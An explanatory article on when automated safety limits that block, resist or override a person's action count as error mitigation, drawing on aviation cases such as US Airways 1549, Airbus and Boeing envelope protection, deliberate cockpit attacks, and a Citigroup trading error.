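# When automated safety limits on human choice count as error mitigation

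## What an automated limit on human choice is

An automated limit is a mechanism by which a machine blocks, resists or replaces a person's action for safety reasons, without first requesting the person's approval. Engineers have put such limits into airliners, fighter jets, cars, drones, hospital prescribing software and AI assistants. Some limits stop only unintended actions, while others stop deliberate ones. An onlooker often cannot tell whether the person intended the action that was stopped.

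On US Airways Flight 1549, the flight-control software both protected the captain against a mistake and limited his choice. On 15 January 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A320, hit a flock of Canada geese, lost thrust in both engines and came down on the Hudson River. Just above the water, the captain pulled back on his sidestick, the small hand controller that steers the aircraft, to raise the nose for touchdown. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, the software inhibited the manoeuvre. Using a simulation by Airbus, the National Transportation Safety Board found in *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) that the software had weakened the captain's backward inputs over the last 50 feet, although the wing was still about 3.5 degrees short of a stall. The software let him pull the stick all the way back without any risk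 of a stall, which could have dropped the aircraft onto the river, but it also raised the nose less than he was asking for. Airbus's training had not covered that second effect.

### What the pilot was asking for

A wing produces lift by meeting the oncoming air at an angle, called the angle of attack. This is different from how high the nose points. An aircraft that sinks fast with its nose level has a large angle of attack. Lift grows with this angle up to a critical value. Past that value, the air no longer follows the top of the wing, lift falls, and the aircraft drops. Pilots call this a stall, which is unrelated to an engine stopping. For Flight 1549, at its weight and flap setting, the maximum angle of attack was 17.5 degrees, and the aircraft touched down at between 13 and 14 degrees.

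To recover from a stall, a pilot must lower the nose, which a person near the ground strongly wants to avoid. Dave Carbaugh, a chief pilot at Boeing, told a seminar that crews naturally respond to a stall by continuing to pull back (Flight Safety Foundation, *Rebuilding Stall Defenses*, 2010). This makes the stall an unusually good target for an automated limit, because a pilot who pulls into a stall is trying to climb, but pulling makes the aircraft descend.

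Load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight, in units of g. In steady level flight it equals 1. In a level turn, the lift tilts with the wings and only part of it holds the aircraft up, so the wings must produce more. The load factor is then 1/cos φ, where φ is the bank angle, which is about 1.15 g at 30 degrees and 2 g at 60. Stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor, so an aircraft in a 60-degree turn stalls at a speed about 41% higher than in level flight. High loads also strain the structure, so designers set a maximum.

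In older aircraft, cables or hydraulic lines carry the pilot's movements to the surfaces on the wings and tail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick sends electrical signals to computers, which direct the machinery that moves the surfaces. Charles Billings (1991) points out in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, a study for NASA, that the designer of such an aircraft can let it handle worse and worse as it nears the edge of its "envelope" (its safe range of speeds, attitudes, loads and angles of attack), or can make that edge impossible to cross. Engineers call both envelope protection, but Billings thought the name "envelope limitation" suited the second better.

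### Warning, resistance, refusal, takeover

A warning is the weakest response a machine can make to a dangerous action. A parking sensor beeps as the car backs towards a wall, but the driver can keep backing. Strictly, a warning is not an automated limit, since it does not restrict the action. It still belongs at the bottom of the scale because it is often the alternative a designer gives up when choosing something stronger, and because it can be very effective. Ground proximity warning systems, which alert a crew that the aircraft is getting too close to the terrain, entered airliners in 1975, and Billings credits them with a sharp fall in accidents in which crews flew a controllable aircraft into the ground. He also reports that early versions gave so many false alarms that some crews distrusted genuine ones, with tragic results.

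The next form is resistance, where the action still works but takes more effort. Some cars stiffen the steering wheel when the driver drifts over a lane marking, but a firmer push takes the car across. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11, an airliner that entered service around 1990, resisted high angles of attack in this way, and its pilots could override the protection by applying extra force to the controls. A soft limit is one that a person can overcome at once, by extra effort or by confirming the command.

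When a limit works by refusal, the command has no effect. If a driver selects reverse at motorway speed, a modern automatic gearbox stays in a forward gear. In the A320, the pilot cannot use the stick to take the aircraft past certain values of bank, pitch and angle of attack. Billings notes that a pilot can get past these limits only by switching off parts of the flight-control computers or by flying below the values at which the protection cuts out. For a pilot with only seconds to respond, they are therefore hard limits, meaning that the person cannot overcome them at the moment they take effect.

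Takeover is the strongest form of automated limit. The machine acts in the person's place, as when a car brakes because the driver has not.

An override is an action by which one party, human or machine, sets aside the other's command. Authority is the power to decide what the system does when human and machine disagree. Under a soft limit, the person keeps authority and can get past the limit by insisting. Under a hard limit, Billings argues that authority passes to the designers, even though the machine appears to have it. The designers decided years earlier what the system would do, and now hold "the position of ultimate command".

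The phrase "without asking" in the definition also excludes much ordinary automation. An autopilot that holds the height a pilot has selected is carrying out the pilot's instruction. The A320 will not begin a pre-programmed descent from cruising height until the pilot enables it, which Billings calls management by consent. By contrast, an automated limit follows the designer's instructions and requires no action or attention from the pilot.

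### Supplying an action and blocking one

Automatic braking and lane-change blocking both override a driver. Automatic braking takes an action that the driver failed to take, while lane-change blocking prevents one that he is attempting, such as steering left when a car is in his blind spot.

When a machine blocks an action, the attempted action gives it some evidence of what the person wants. A driver who is steering left wants to go left, even if the machine cannot determine his reason. Inaction is harder to interpret, and it is all a machine has to work from when it supplies an action the person has not taken. Billings pointed out that if a pilot deliberately decides to do nothing, an observer cannot distinguish that decision from a failure to act.

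Pilots occasionally forget to lower the wheels before landing, so the Piper Aircraft Company fitted its Arrow series of light aircraft with a device that lowered them automatically. A small tube in the propeller's airstream sensed low power and low speed, which usually mean that the aircraft is about to land. The device worked well, according to Billings. But pilots also fly slowly at high altitude to practise manoeuvres, and the tube's readings were then the same as on an approach to land. To keep the wheels up, a pilot had to keep pressing a bypass switch, which was difficult when flying took both hands. This takeover was a soft limit because the pilot could override it, though doing so was tiring. The four forms are ordered by how far the machine goes, not by how easily the person can undo what it does.

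An automated system that acts when it shouldn't can also do a kind of harm that wrongly blocking an action cannot, because acting changes the situation. After the Second World War, some propeller aircraft were very hard to control if an engine failed on take-off. Designers added a system that detected the loss of thrust and turned the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to reduce drag. It gave critical help when it worked. But Billings reports that several accidents followed when such systems shut down engines that were working properly, and they gave the pilots no notice before acting. Blocking does the most harm in an emergency where the forbidden action would have saved the aircraft.

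### Where a limit can reach the flight path

Most of the aviation cases concern flight path management. The FAA's advisory circular AC 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (2022), defines this as the "planning, execution, and assurance of the guidance and control of aircraft trajectory and energy", whether in flight or on the ground. Energy here mainly means the aircraft's speed and height, which a pilot can trade for each other. The job is to decide where the aircraft should go and how fast, fly it there by hand or through automation, and keep checking that it is going there. The circular is advice to airlines and training centres and does not have the force of law. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *New Guidance for Flight Path Management*, the FAA said it drafted the circular because loss of control in flight remained one of the leading causes of accidents, partly because crews failed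 to manage the flight path.

Automation can limit the pilot in planning, execution and assurance, which means checking. In planning, Billings suggested that computers check route entries for plausibility. On a flight in the eastern hemisphere, for example, a waypoint at a western longitude between two eastern ones is probably a typing mistake. Asking the pilot to confirm the entry would be a soft limit, and rejecting it would be a hard limit. In execution, envelope protection limits what the pilot can do with the stick. The FAA lists it among the automated systems of a modern cockpit, alongside the autopilot and the automatic throttle. In assurance, ground proximity systems warn the pilot, and systems in some fighter jets pull the aircraft up without waiting for the pilot.

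The FAA is wary of sorting cockpit automation into "levels" because crews switch the autopilot, autothrottle and guidance displays on and off in whatever combination suits the moment, and these combinations have no single order from less to more automated. The ranking of the four forms of limit calls for the same caution, because it applies to single interventions and one aircraft may contain several.

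The circular emphasizes that pilots are responsible for the flight path at all times and that each pilot must be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand. Yet envelope protection can override a pilot's command, and the pilot is still responsible for the result.

### Who stays in command

Billings had tried to address that mismatch three decades earlier with human-centred automation, which he defined as automation that works cooperatively with human operators towards stated objectives. The National Academies later used his definition in a report. The first principle of his approach is that the human operator must be in command.

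In rough outline, the argument starts from the law, which makes the pilot in command responsible for the safety of the flight and grants nearly unlimited authority to match. Automation fails, and digital systems in particular fail in ways that nobody predicts, so somebody must notice the failure, make up for it and keep flying. On this argument, automation must never be able to prevent the pilot from doing so. To command, the pilot must also be involved in the operation, and to be involved he must be informed. The automated systems must behave predictably so that he can monitor them. SKYbrary's *Cockpit Automation* gives a reason to take involvement seriously, since automation tends to turn pilots into monitors, a role that people perform badly over long periods.

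Billings also wanted to keep people in charge because he thought no computer could cope with the variety of weather and mechanical failures that crews meet. He made that judgement in 1991, and it weakens as computers improve. The argument from responsibility does not depend on it. If the pilot must answer for the outcome, a limit that removes his authority prevents him from doing what the law expects of him.

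For that reason Billings advised designers to let pilots exceed normal limits unless there were "truly compelling reasons" not to. He cited a crew that had to bank a wide-body airliner to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, and pilots who had exceeded their aircraft's load limits and nearly always recovered, though with damage. But he conceded that such emergencies are too rare for the evidence to settle the matter. They are also cases that somebody lived to report or investigate, and they don't show how many pilots would have broken an aircraft that a hard limit would have protected.

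Another of Billings's principles is that automated systems must be able to monitor the human operator. By his figure, human error contributes to roughly two-thirds of airline accidents. He distinguished two ways of reducing the harm from error. Error resistance means making mistakes hard to commit, through simple systems and unambiguous displays. A plug that fits its socket only one way round is error-resistant. Error tolerance means building the system to trap the mistakes people still make, or to soften their effects, as an undo button does in a word processor. Billings gives the A320's envelope limits as an example of tolerance, since the software prevents a stall after the pilot has already pulled too hard.

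The line between the two is not entirely firm. Elsewhere in the same study, Billings counts software that forbids certain actions as a form of error resistance, and an envelope limit could also fit that description. Error mitigation means reducing harm from human errors, either by preventing the errors or by stopping their consequences, so it covers both.

Neither term settles whether there was an error to begin with. Billings gives two examples of commands that a computer might ask a pilot to confirm. One is shutting the fuel valves to both engines of a twin-engined airliner in flight, which crews have done at least twice and which is almost certainly a mistake. The other is depressurizing the cabin by hand, which is probably also a mistake, but may be the right thing to do if the cabin is full of smoke. A computer that blocked the first command would rarely stop a pilot from doing something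 deliberate. Blocking the second would protect most of the pilots who gave the command, but it would also stop a pilot who was trying to clear smoke. Billings wanted the computer to ask for confirmation in that case, and he held that a machine can monitor a person properly only if it has knowledge of what the person intends. Automated limits usually act without that knowledge, so each one should be assessed for whether it blocks deliberate choices as well as mistakes.

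## Error, rule-breaking and deliberate harm

Whether a limit blocks mistakes or choices depends on what counts as a mistake. In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason gave a widely used definition: a person errs when a planned series of actions fails to achieve its intended result and the failure is not due to chance. Someone who goes out for milk and comes home with cream has made an error, but someone who doesn't get the milk because a falling roof tile stops him on the way has not.

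James Reason divided errors into slips, lapses and mistakes. In a slip, the plan is sound but the person carries out the wrong action, usually through inattention, as when a driver who means to brake presses the accelerator. In a lapse, memory fails, as when a pilot answers a radio call and forgets to lower the wheels. In a mistake, the plan itself is wrong. In January 1989 the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 felt heavy vibration, concluded that the right engine was failing and shut it down. They carried out their plan correctly, but the damaged engine was the left one. It failed on the approach, and the aircraft crashed near Kegworth in England, killing 47 people.

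A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually without a wish to cause harm. For example, a mechanic might skip a required inspection because he has done it hundreds of times and never found anything. James Reason treated sabotage separately because a saboteur intends to cause damage as well as break the rule.

An error is therefore a failure by the person's own standard, while a violation breaks a standard someone else set. A driver doing 50 in a 30 zone commits a violation if he saw the sign, but makes an error if he missed it and meant to keep to the limit. Even a perfect recording of his foot on the pedal could not distinguish the two cases.

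### The endorsement test

This definition suggests a way to sort automated limits. When a machine stops someone from doing something, the test is whether she would accept being stopped if she were fully attentive at that moment and aware of the relevant facts. If so, the limit served her own purpose and counts as error mitigation. Otherwise, it took a choice away from her, whether or not the choice was a good one. This endorsement test was made for this discussion and is not an industry standard.

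"Aware of the relevant facts" has to mean aware of facts that somebody could have known at the time, and these can't include how things turned out. If a faulty sensor stops a driver from turning left, and he hears an hour later that a bridge on that road collapsed, he will be glad of the fault. But the sensor's action doesn't count as error mitigation, because it helped him only by luck.

The imagined person must also keep her own aims and appetite for risk when she is made better informed. If she were also made prudent enough, she would accept almost any safety limit, and the test would approve almost all of them. The test has the same structure as John Stuart Mill's case of a man who steps onto a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe.

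An automated limit that stops a slip clearly counts as error mitigation. A driver who hits the accelerator while trying to brake would be glad if the car cut the power. Lapses are nearly as clear, although a machine that supplies a forgotten action has to infer the person's intention from inaction, with the difficulties that Billings described.

Mistakes are harder to classify. The Kegworth crew would surely have accepted a system that refused to shut down their healthy engine, because they were wrong about which engine was damaged and nobody wants to shut down the wrong one. The answer is less clear for a driver who pulls out to overtake with a lorry coming the other way. If he has misjudged the lorry's speed, he would accept being held back once he knew the true speed. If he has judged it correctly and is content with a thin margin, he would object that the car's designer is more timid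 than he is. In many mistakes of judgement, the driver is both slightly wrong about the speed and slightly bolder than the designer, so it isn't obvious whether he would accept the limit after hearing only the facts.

Violations usually fail the test. The mechanic knows he is skipping the inspection, and a driver who speeds on purpose knows how fast he is going. A violation can pass if the person knowingly breaks the rule but is unaware of something else. A driver who speeds on a road he thinks is dry might well accept an intervention once he learned about the ice around the bend.

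A limit can fail the test and still be justified, most obviously when it protects other people. The test applies to each intervention separately, so the same limit can pass on one occasion and fail on another. For example, a pilot may be glad that her aircraft has envelope protection and still be right to resent it on the one day she needs to bank more steeply than it allows.

### The US$444 billion basket

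The *Final Notice* (2024) in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Citigroup's London subsidiary records one intervention almost minute by minute. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at the firm meant to sell a basket of European shares worth US$58 million to offset part of a client's deal. The order screen accepted the size of a basket either as a sum of money or as a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units, which were worth roughly US$7,700 each, and so created a basket of US$444 billion.

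This was a slip, because the trader had the right number but entered it in the wrong field. The trader then checked the field that normally showed the basket's total value, but it relied on an outside price feed that was not working that morning. Without a price, the software multiplied the number of units by minus one and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of US$58 million. Other fields displayed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

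The order system had both hard and soft limits, which the regulators call blocks. When the trader tried to send the basket, a window listed 711 warnings of both sorts together, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without scrolling down.

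| Stage | Value | Share orders |
|---|---|---|
| Sale the trader intended | US$58 million | – |
| Basket the trader entered | US$444 billion | 349 |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | US$248 billion | 58 |
| Passed on after the trader overrode the soft warnings | US$196 billion | 291 |
| Rejected at the next system | US$7 billion | 7 |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | US$189 billion | 284 |
| Suspended during trading | US$163 billion | 242 |
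| Sold before the trader cancelled | US$1.4 billion | – |

One of the soft blocks was set to trigger when a whole basket exceeded US$100 million. It did trigger, but because it relied on the same missing price data, it displayed a message that the value could not be found instead of showing the total. A final confirmation window then showed the correct remaining total of about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

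Little of the basket reached the market because the algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the day. Even so, one index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost US$48 million. At 09:07 the trader noticed a large and growing bet against European shares on another screen. The trader went back, found the error and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10. The two teams that were supposed to watch for such errors had not raised the alarm.

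This is a rare case in which the result of the endorsement test can be observed. The trader stopped the order as soon as they were attentive and informed, so the hard blocks that had cancelled US$248 billion of it fourteen minutes earlier did what the trader would have wanted.

The soft warnings failed. In principle, such warnings suit a slip well because the person has no wish to override them, but they work only if the person takes in the message. Here the trader saw 711 lines of warnings and could dismiss most of them at once with a button. The PRA concluded that the warnings had limited value because traders could click through them easily.

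The hard blocks failed differently, because they applied to each stock separately, at US$2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that got through were each within those limits, averaging less than US$700 million, but together they came to more than 3,000 times what the trader meant to sell. A hard block on the total would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at US$4 billion by the time of the trade. The London desk got the same limit eleven days after the incident.

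That block seems to cause little inconvenience. A trader who meant to trade a US$5 billion basket would have to split it or get somebody to raise the limit, and might get a worse price because of the delay. But trading limits can also obstruct intended trades. Another control suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. Citigroup staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it for two years. The FCA found that the 5% setting would have reduced the amount sold.

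### The objection from hindsight

The trader's case looks like a clear error. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex machines, would be suspicious of that impression. In *Behind Human Error* (2010), they and their colleagues argued that "error" is a label people attach to an action after it has turned out badly. Someone who knows the outcome can trace a single sequence of events back from it and is amazed that the person missed so many signs. But at the time, the person had many signals, most of them irrelevant, and did what made sense given what he could see.

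The Citigroup trade supports them quite well. The trader checked a field that should have exposed the error and found the expected number there. The separate tool for building such baskets was unavailable that morning. Classifying the event only as a "slip" leaves out the dead price feed and the 18-line window, which are the things an engineer can fix. Whether an action is called an error also depends on its result. Traders had presumably overridden soft warnings on many ordinary mornings, and since nothing happened, nobody called it an error. The pilots Billings mentioned, who banked an airliner to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, would have received very different press coverage if the manoeuvre had broken the aircraft.

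As an objection to automated limits, though, this overlooks a difference between investigators and designers. An investigator can wait for the outcome before choosing a word for the action, but a designer has to specify in advance which actions the machine will block, in terms of things it can measure. A rule such as "Cancel any basket above US$4 billion" can be applied without judging whether anyone has made an error, and the New York desk had a limit of that kind nine years before the London trade. Whether the limit is a good one depends on all the baskets that traders will ever enter, and an engineer can start to assess it without knowing how any of them turned out.

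Hindsight can also bias an earlier step, when the designer decides what to block. Designers learn from accident reports, which are a biased sample of what people do. If a manoeuvre appears in ten reports, it looks like an obvious thing to forbid, but crews may also use it a thousand times a year to get out of trouble without anyone writing a report. Woods and Dekker's argument therefore gives designers a reason to check records of ordinary operations before imposing a hard limit. It is also why the endorsement test excludes outcomes.

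### When the pilot means to crash

The FCA mentions in passing that a hard block on the whole basket also reduces the damage someone could do by deliberately abusing the order system. It adds that the trade of May 2022 was not deliberate. But the same block would have stopped a criminal, who would not have endorsed it.

A much more violent case of this problem occurred in aviation on 30 September 2026, when two pilots fought in the cockpit of flydubai flight FZ1073, a Boeing 737 MAX 8 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv. Outlook India's *Who Is Captain Smit Machchhar?* reports that the airline confirmed an altercation on the flight deck and that the United Arab Emirates' aviation regulator called it a security incident. According to the Russian agency Prime, the country's prosecutors made preliminary findings that the co-pilot attacked the captain with the aircraft's emergency axe and tried to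 take control, in an attempted act of terrorism.

In Al-Oraibi's *Smit Machchhar interview* (2026), the captain, Smit Machchhar, described the attack from his hospital bed. It began at 34,000 feet, and the aircraft dived, climbed and dived again. According to preliminary tracking data in NDTV's *How Boeing Design Helped flydubai Plane Despite Losing 32,000 Feet Per Minute*, the aircraft flew at about 690 miles per hour, some 60 above its normal maximum. Machchhar said he pushed the cockpit door open from the inside while lying wounded on the floor and still under attack, according to Antena 3's *Pilotul FlyDubai, atacat de copilot, povestește lupta din cockpit*. Passengers and off-duty crew overpowered the co-pilot, and the aircraft landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia.

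In Globes' *מי יכול לפתוח את דלת הקוקפיט, וכיצד מפעילים את אות החירום?*, a former captain at the Israeli airline El Al said the sudden descent meant that the autopilot was off. He thought the struggle had probably jolted the control column and disconnected it. The aircraft is designed to let a pilot override the autopilot by pushing hard on the column, so that he can act at once if it malfunctions, but anyone who pushes hard on the column can override it in the same way.

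If the prosecutors are right, the co-pilot knew what he was doing. More attention and better information would not have changed his decision, and he would have rejected any limit that stopped him. Such a limit would therefore be a security measure rather than error mitigation, justified by the need to protect the more than 170 people on board. It would not be paternalism either, since its purpose would not be his own good.

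The difference between error and deliberate harm affects which limits work. A warning or a request for confirmation can prevent an error because the person does not want the outcome. A hostile pilot will confirm every request, push as hard as the controls require and look for the switch that turns the protection off. A soft limit, which he can override, will delay him at most. Stopping him reliably requires a limit that cannot be overridden from the cockpit.

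That lock also restricts honest pilots, because an aircraft can measure what a pilot does with the controls but not why. The steep, fast descent a hostile pilot wants is also what an honest pilot needs when there is smoke in the cabin or it has lost pressure. A hostile pilot would also know any code that honest pilots use to lift the lock, since they have the same job and training. Requiring two people to agree to lift it would help against a lone attacker, but an honest pilot whose colleague had collapsed would be unable to lift it.

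A cockpit door lock can keep out the wrong person. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted doors that pilots can lock from the inside to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner waited for the captain to leave the cockpit, locked him out and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. On the flydubai aircraft, people in the cabin could help because the honest pilot was still in the cockpit and could reach the door.

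### Uninterruptible autopilots and soft walls

In 2006 Boeing patented an aircraft lock of this sort, an autopilot that would take over during a hijacking and land the aircraft. The pilots could activate it, people on the ground could do so by radio, or a sensor could trigger it if someone tried to force the cockpit door. After that, nobody on board could regain control, and the system would draw power from circuits that people in the cabin and cockpit couldn't reach. The design is both a takeover and a hard limit. It became known as the "uninterruptible autopilot".

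Anyone in the cockpit can close the lock but nobody there can open it, so a hostile pilot gains little by using it. A wounded captain would have needed only a second at the button. However, an honest crew could not take back an aircraft if the system started by accident or set a bad course. The radio link also moves the power to crash an aircraft from the cockpit to anyone who can break into the link. According to Prime's *WSJ* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported that manufacturers had never put such systems into airliners because of the risk of hacking.

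Soon after the 2001 attacks, Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had proposed Soft Walls, a system with no radio link. Each aircraft would carry a map of forbidden zones, such as city centres, and track its own position. As it neared a zone, the flight-control computers would add a turn away from it to the pilot's commands. The pilot could counteract this at first, but the added turn would grow until the aircraft turned away regardless, which made the system a hard limit. It would have no off switch, because a hijacker could use one.

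Pilots objected that they might have to enter a forbidden zone in an emergency, and that an error in the map or the positioning equipment could steer a working aircraft away from safety. Lee replied to the first point that no emergency could justify trying to land in the middle of Manhattan. His reply is persuasive for a zone drawn tightly around the towers, but Flight 1549 landed on the Hudson right beside Manhattan, and a larger zone might have covered the only good place to land. A tight zone leaves little room to turn an airliner away in time, so the map-maker has to choose between protecting the buildings well and leaving pilots their escape routes.

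Soft Walls would also not have saved the passengers on the Germanwings flight, who died on a mountainside that no one would have thought to mark as a forbidden zone. To stop a dive like that, the system would have to treat all ground except runways as forbidden.

Deliberate crashes have become relatively more important as other causes of accidents have declined. At least 800 people have died since 2005 in crashes that US officials suspect or have confirmed were deliberate, according to *Cel mai mare pericol la zborul cu avionul* (Arvinte, 2026), a Romanian retelling of the *Journal*'s report. The Germanwings crash is officially accepted as deliberate, but for several of the largest crashes in the count, local investigators have not reached the same conclusion as the US officials.

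Boeing's executives have privately discussed the threat of deliberate crashes, and the company wants to address it in its next generation of aircraft. According to Prime's summary of the *Journal*'s report, pilots would keep final authority over how the aircraft flies, while new automated safeguards would make it harder to crash by accident or on purpose. Boeing declined to comment to the newspaper on preventing deliberate crashes, but said it supported legislation on pilots' mental health.

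If pilots keep the final say, the safeguards against them can only be soft limits. The delay these create can still protect passengers if somebody is able to use it. On the flydubai aircraft, other people were close by and able to act, so an extra minute could matter a lot to them. The captain of the Germanwings flight had about ten minutes, but they did not help him because he couldn't open the cockpit door. Protecting passengers in that situation would take a hard limit, and according to this report, Boeing does not intend to go that far.

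### Two fuel switches

All this assumes that one can tell an error from an attack, at least afterwards. On 12 June 2025, Air India Flight 171, a Boeing 787, took off from Ahmedabad for London. According to the preliminary findings reported in Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?*, the switches that control fuel to its two engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart, about three seconds after liftoff. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he had not. Within 10 to 14 seconds both switches were back at "run" and the engines began to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The crash killed 260 people.

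India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau has not established why the switches moved. They have a locking feature to prevent accidental movement, and in 2018 the FAA advised airlines to inspect it because it might be disengaged on some aircraft. According to AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed*, Air India told the investigators that it had not carried out these voluntary inspections. In July 2026 the Indian government told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism and that the manufacturer was still examining the wider thrust control unit (IANS, *Air India Crash*, 2026).

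NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* mentions that the inquiry also included a psychological autopsy, which is a line of investigation and not a finding. The government told the Supreme Court on 18 November 2026 that the investigation was almost over. A pilots' federation has asked investigators to also examine a 2022 electrical fire on the same aircraft, and Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* reports that the final report still has no date. There is no official finding that either pilot acted deliberately or made a slip.

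If a pilot moved the switches by a slip, a system that blocked fuel cut-off for the first minute after take-off might have saved everyone, and the pilot would have endorsed it. If somebody moved them on purpose, the block would have worked only as a security measure, and only for that minute, because a hostile pilot could have waited for it to end. If the cause was a technical fault, there was no human action to limit, and whether the block would have helped depends on where in the system the fault lay.

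The block would leave an engine fire burning for up to a minute longer, because the cutoff switch is one of the ways a crew can stop feeding fuel to it. The delay is less serious because airliners must be able to climb on one engine, and airlines commonly train crews to fly to a safe height before shutting anything down. But a minute is a long time if the fire is spreading towards the wing, and the crew might have good reason not to wait.

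A narrower block would let pilots cut off one engine but not the second while the aircraft was low. The crew could still deal with an ordinary engine fire, but the block would get in the way when both engines were in trouble, as can happen after a bird strike. Boeing's checklist for the loss of both engines has the crew restart them by moving both switches to cutoff and back to run, so the block would have to release itself once the engines had lost power. It would also have to release for a second fire, which means relying on the fire sensors in an engine that is already damaged. Each exception makes a false intervention less likely but adds another way for the system to fail.

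A soft limit, like the confirmation that Billings had in mind for this command, would be simpler. The aircraft could require a second, distinct movement before cutting off the remaining engine. This would delay a crew with fires in both engines by a second or two and would probably catch most slips. A pilot who meant to stop both engines would make the second movement too.

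## Hard and soft limits in airliners

Airbus and Boeing, the two largest makers of airliners, disagree about whether the pilot or the computer should have final authority at the edge of the flight envelope. Airbus builds hard limits into its fly-by-wire aircraft, and Boeing builds soft limits into the 777 and 787. Both aim to prevent loss of control in flight, in which a crew stalls, overturns or breaks an aircraft that could have kept flying.

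### What the Airbus sidestick commands

In an older airliner, pulling the control column moves the elevators on the tail by a matching amount, and the pilot watches what happens and corrects it. In an A320, pulling the stick back commands a load factor, and pushing it sideways commands a roll rate of up to 15 degrees per second. The computers then move the control surfaces as needed to produce the commanded result. With the stick centred, they hold about 1 g and the current bank angle, so the aircraft continues as it was.

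The rules for turning stick movements into surface movements are called a control law. "Normal law" applies when the system is healthy. On the A320 it has these limits:

| Quantity | Limit in normal law |
|---|---|
| Load factor, flaps and slats retracted | 2.5 g to −1 g |
| Load factor, flaps or slats extended | 2 g to 0 g |
| Bank angle | 67° |
| Pitch angle | 30° nose-up (less at low speed), 15° nose-down |
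| Angle of attack | A maximum just below the stall, depending on flap setting |
| Speed | Protection begins just above 350 knots or Mach 0.82 |

The bank limit follows from the load limit. A level turn at 2.5 g requires a bank of about 66 degrees, so a steeper level turn would need more lift than the software allows. Up to 33 degrees, the aircraft stays at whatever bank the pilot sets. Beyond that, the pilot has to keep holding the stick over, or the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees. It won't roll past 67 degrees. The crew Billings cited, who banked to 50 degrees to avoid a collision, could have done the same in an A320 at normal speeds.

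As the aircraft slows or the pilot pulls harder, the angle of attack rises. Above a threshold well short of the stall, the stick commands an angle of attack instead of a load factor. A centred stick holds the threshold angle, and a stick pulled fully back gives the maximum permitted angle. Between these two angles, the automatic throttle applies full thrust, wherever the pilot has left the levers. In this mode the bank limit also drops to 45 degrees, because a steeper turn would need more lift than the wing can spare.

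At high speed the software adds a steady nose-up command and gradually reduces how far the pilot can push the nose down. A pilot who holds the stick forward will exceed the maximum speed somewhat, but the aircraft will not keep accelerating in a dive.

### When normal law fails

According to Airbus, these protections keep working after any single failure, but certain combinations of failures remove some or all of them, and the computers then switch to another control law. In "alternate law" the A320 keeps its load-factor limit but loses its pitch and bank limits. It usually also replaces the hard limit on angle of attack with an audible stall warning and a nose-down push that the pilot can overpower. In "direct law" the stick moves the control surfaces much as in an older aircraft, and nothing stops the pilot from stalling.

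An Airbus pilot therefore has hard limits on almost every flight, but may lose them in an emergency. In June 2009 an Air France A330 over the Atlantic lost reliable airspeed readings. Brennan and Li (2017), in *The Design Principles of Flight Deck Automation*, describe how the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft went into alternate law and the first officer raised the nose until the wing stalled. The angle of attack passed 40 degrees and the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet per minute. All 228 people on board died. Normal law would have stopped the same pull at the maximum angle. Nobody can say how far years in a protected aircraft had shaped the way the first officer flew, but the danger that pilots will come to rely on a protection is specific to protections that are nearly always there.

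### Boeing's resistance, and Garmin's

The 777 has a conventional control column and wheel, and its computers change how heavy these controls feel. The wheel feels normal up to about 35 degrees of bank. Past that, it pushes back, and the aircraft returns to about 30 degrees if the pilot lets go. The pilot can still bank further by turning the wheel harder.

Low-speed protection works through trim, which pilots adjust so they don't have to keep pulling or pushing on the column. Below a minimum speed, the computers stop trimming the nose up. To fly slower, the pilot has to keep pulling, and the column vibrates as the stall approaches. An automatic throttle can also add power. The 787 uses the same approach.

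The Boeing 777's limits resist the pilot's inputs but do not block them. Pilots can also bypass the flight computers altogether with a guarded switch on the overhead panel, according to *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a report by an A320 captain for the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American pilots' union. Airbus offers no equivalent. Rogers also mentions unpublished research by Boeing and the test company Calspan, which suggested that increasing the force needed to move a stick works poorly if the stick moves only a little. Airbus may therefore have had little option but to use hard limits once it chose a small sidestick.

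Pilots can also override a soft protection without knowing it, and so lack it when they need it. In July 2013 the crew of an Asiana 777 let the aircraft get too slow on the approach to San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway. Brennan and Li explain that the pilot's changes to the autopilot and automatic throttle had put the throttle into an unusual mode, in which it would not add power to keep the aircraft from slowing too far.

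The cockpit electronics maker Garmin sells a soft-limit system for light aircraft called Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP). It uses the autopilot's motors while the pilot is flying by hand. In a typical installation, the motors begin pushing the controls back when bank passes 45 degrees, push harder as bank increases and release once it has fallen to about 30 degrees. ESP has similar thresholds for pitch and speed. The pilot can overpower the motors, hold down a button to suspend them or switch the function off for a lesson in steep turns. If ESP has been pushing for more than half of the last 20 seconds, the autopilot engages and levels the aircraft, on the assumption that the pilot is disoriented or unconscious. The soft limit then becomes a takeover, but the pilot can cancel it with a button.

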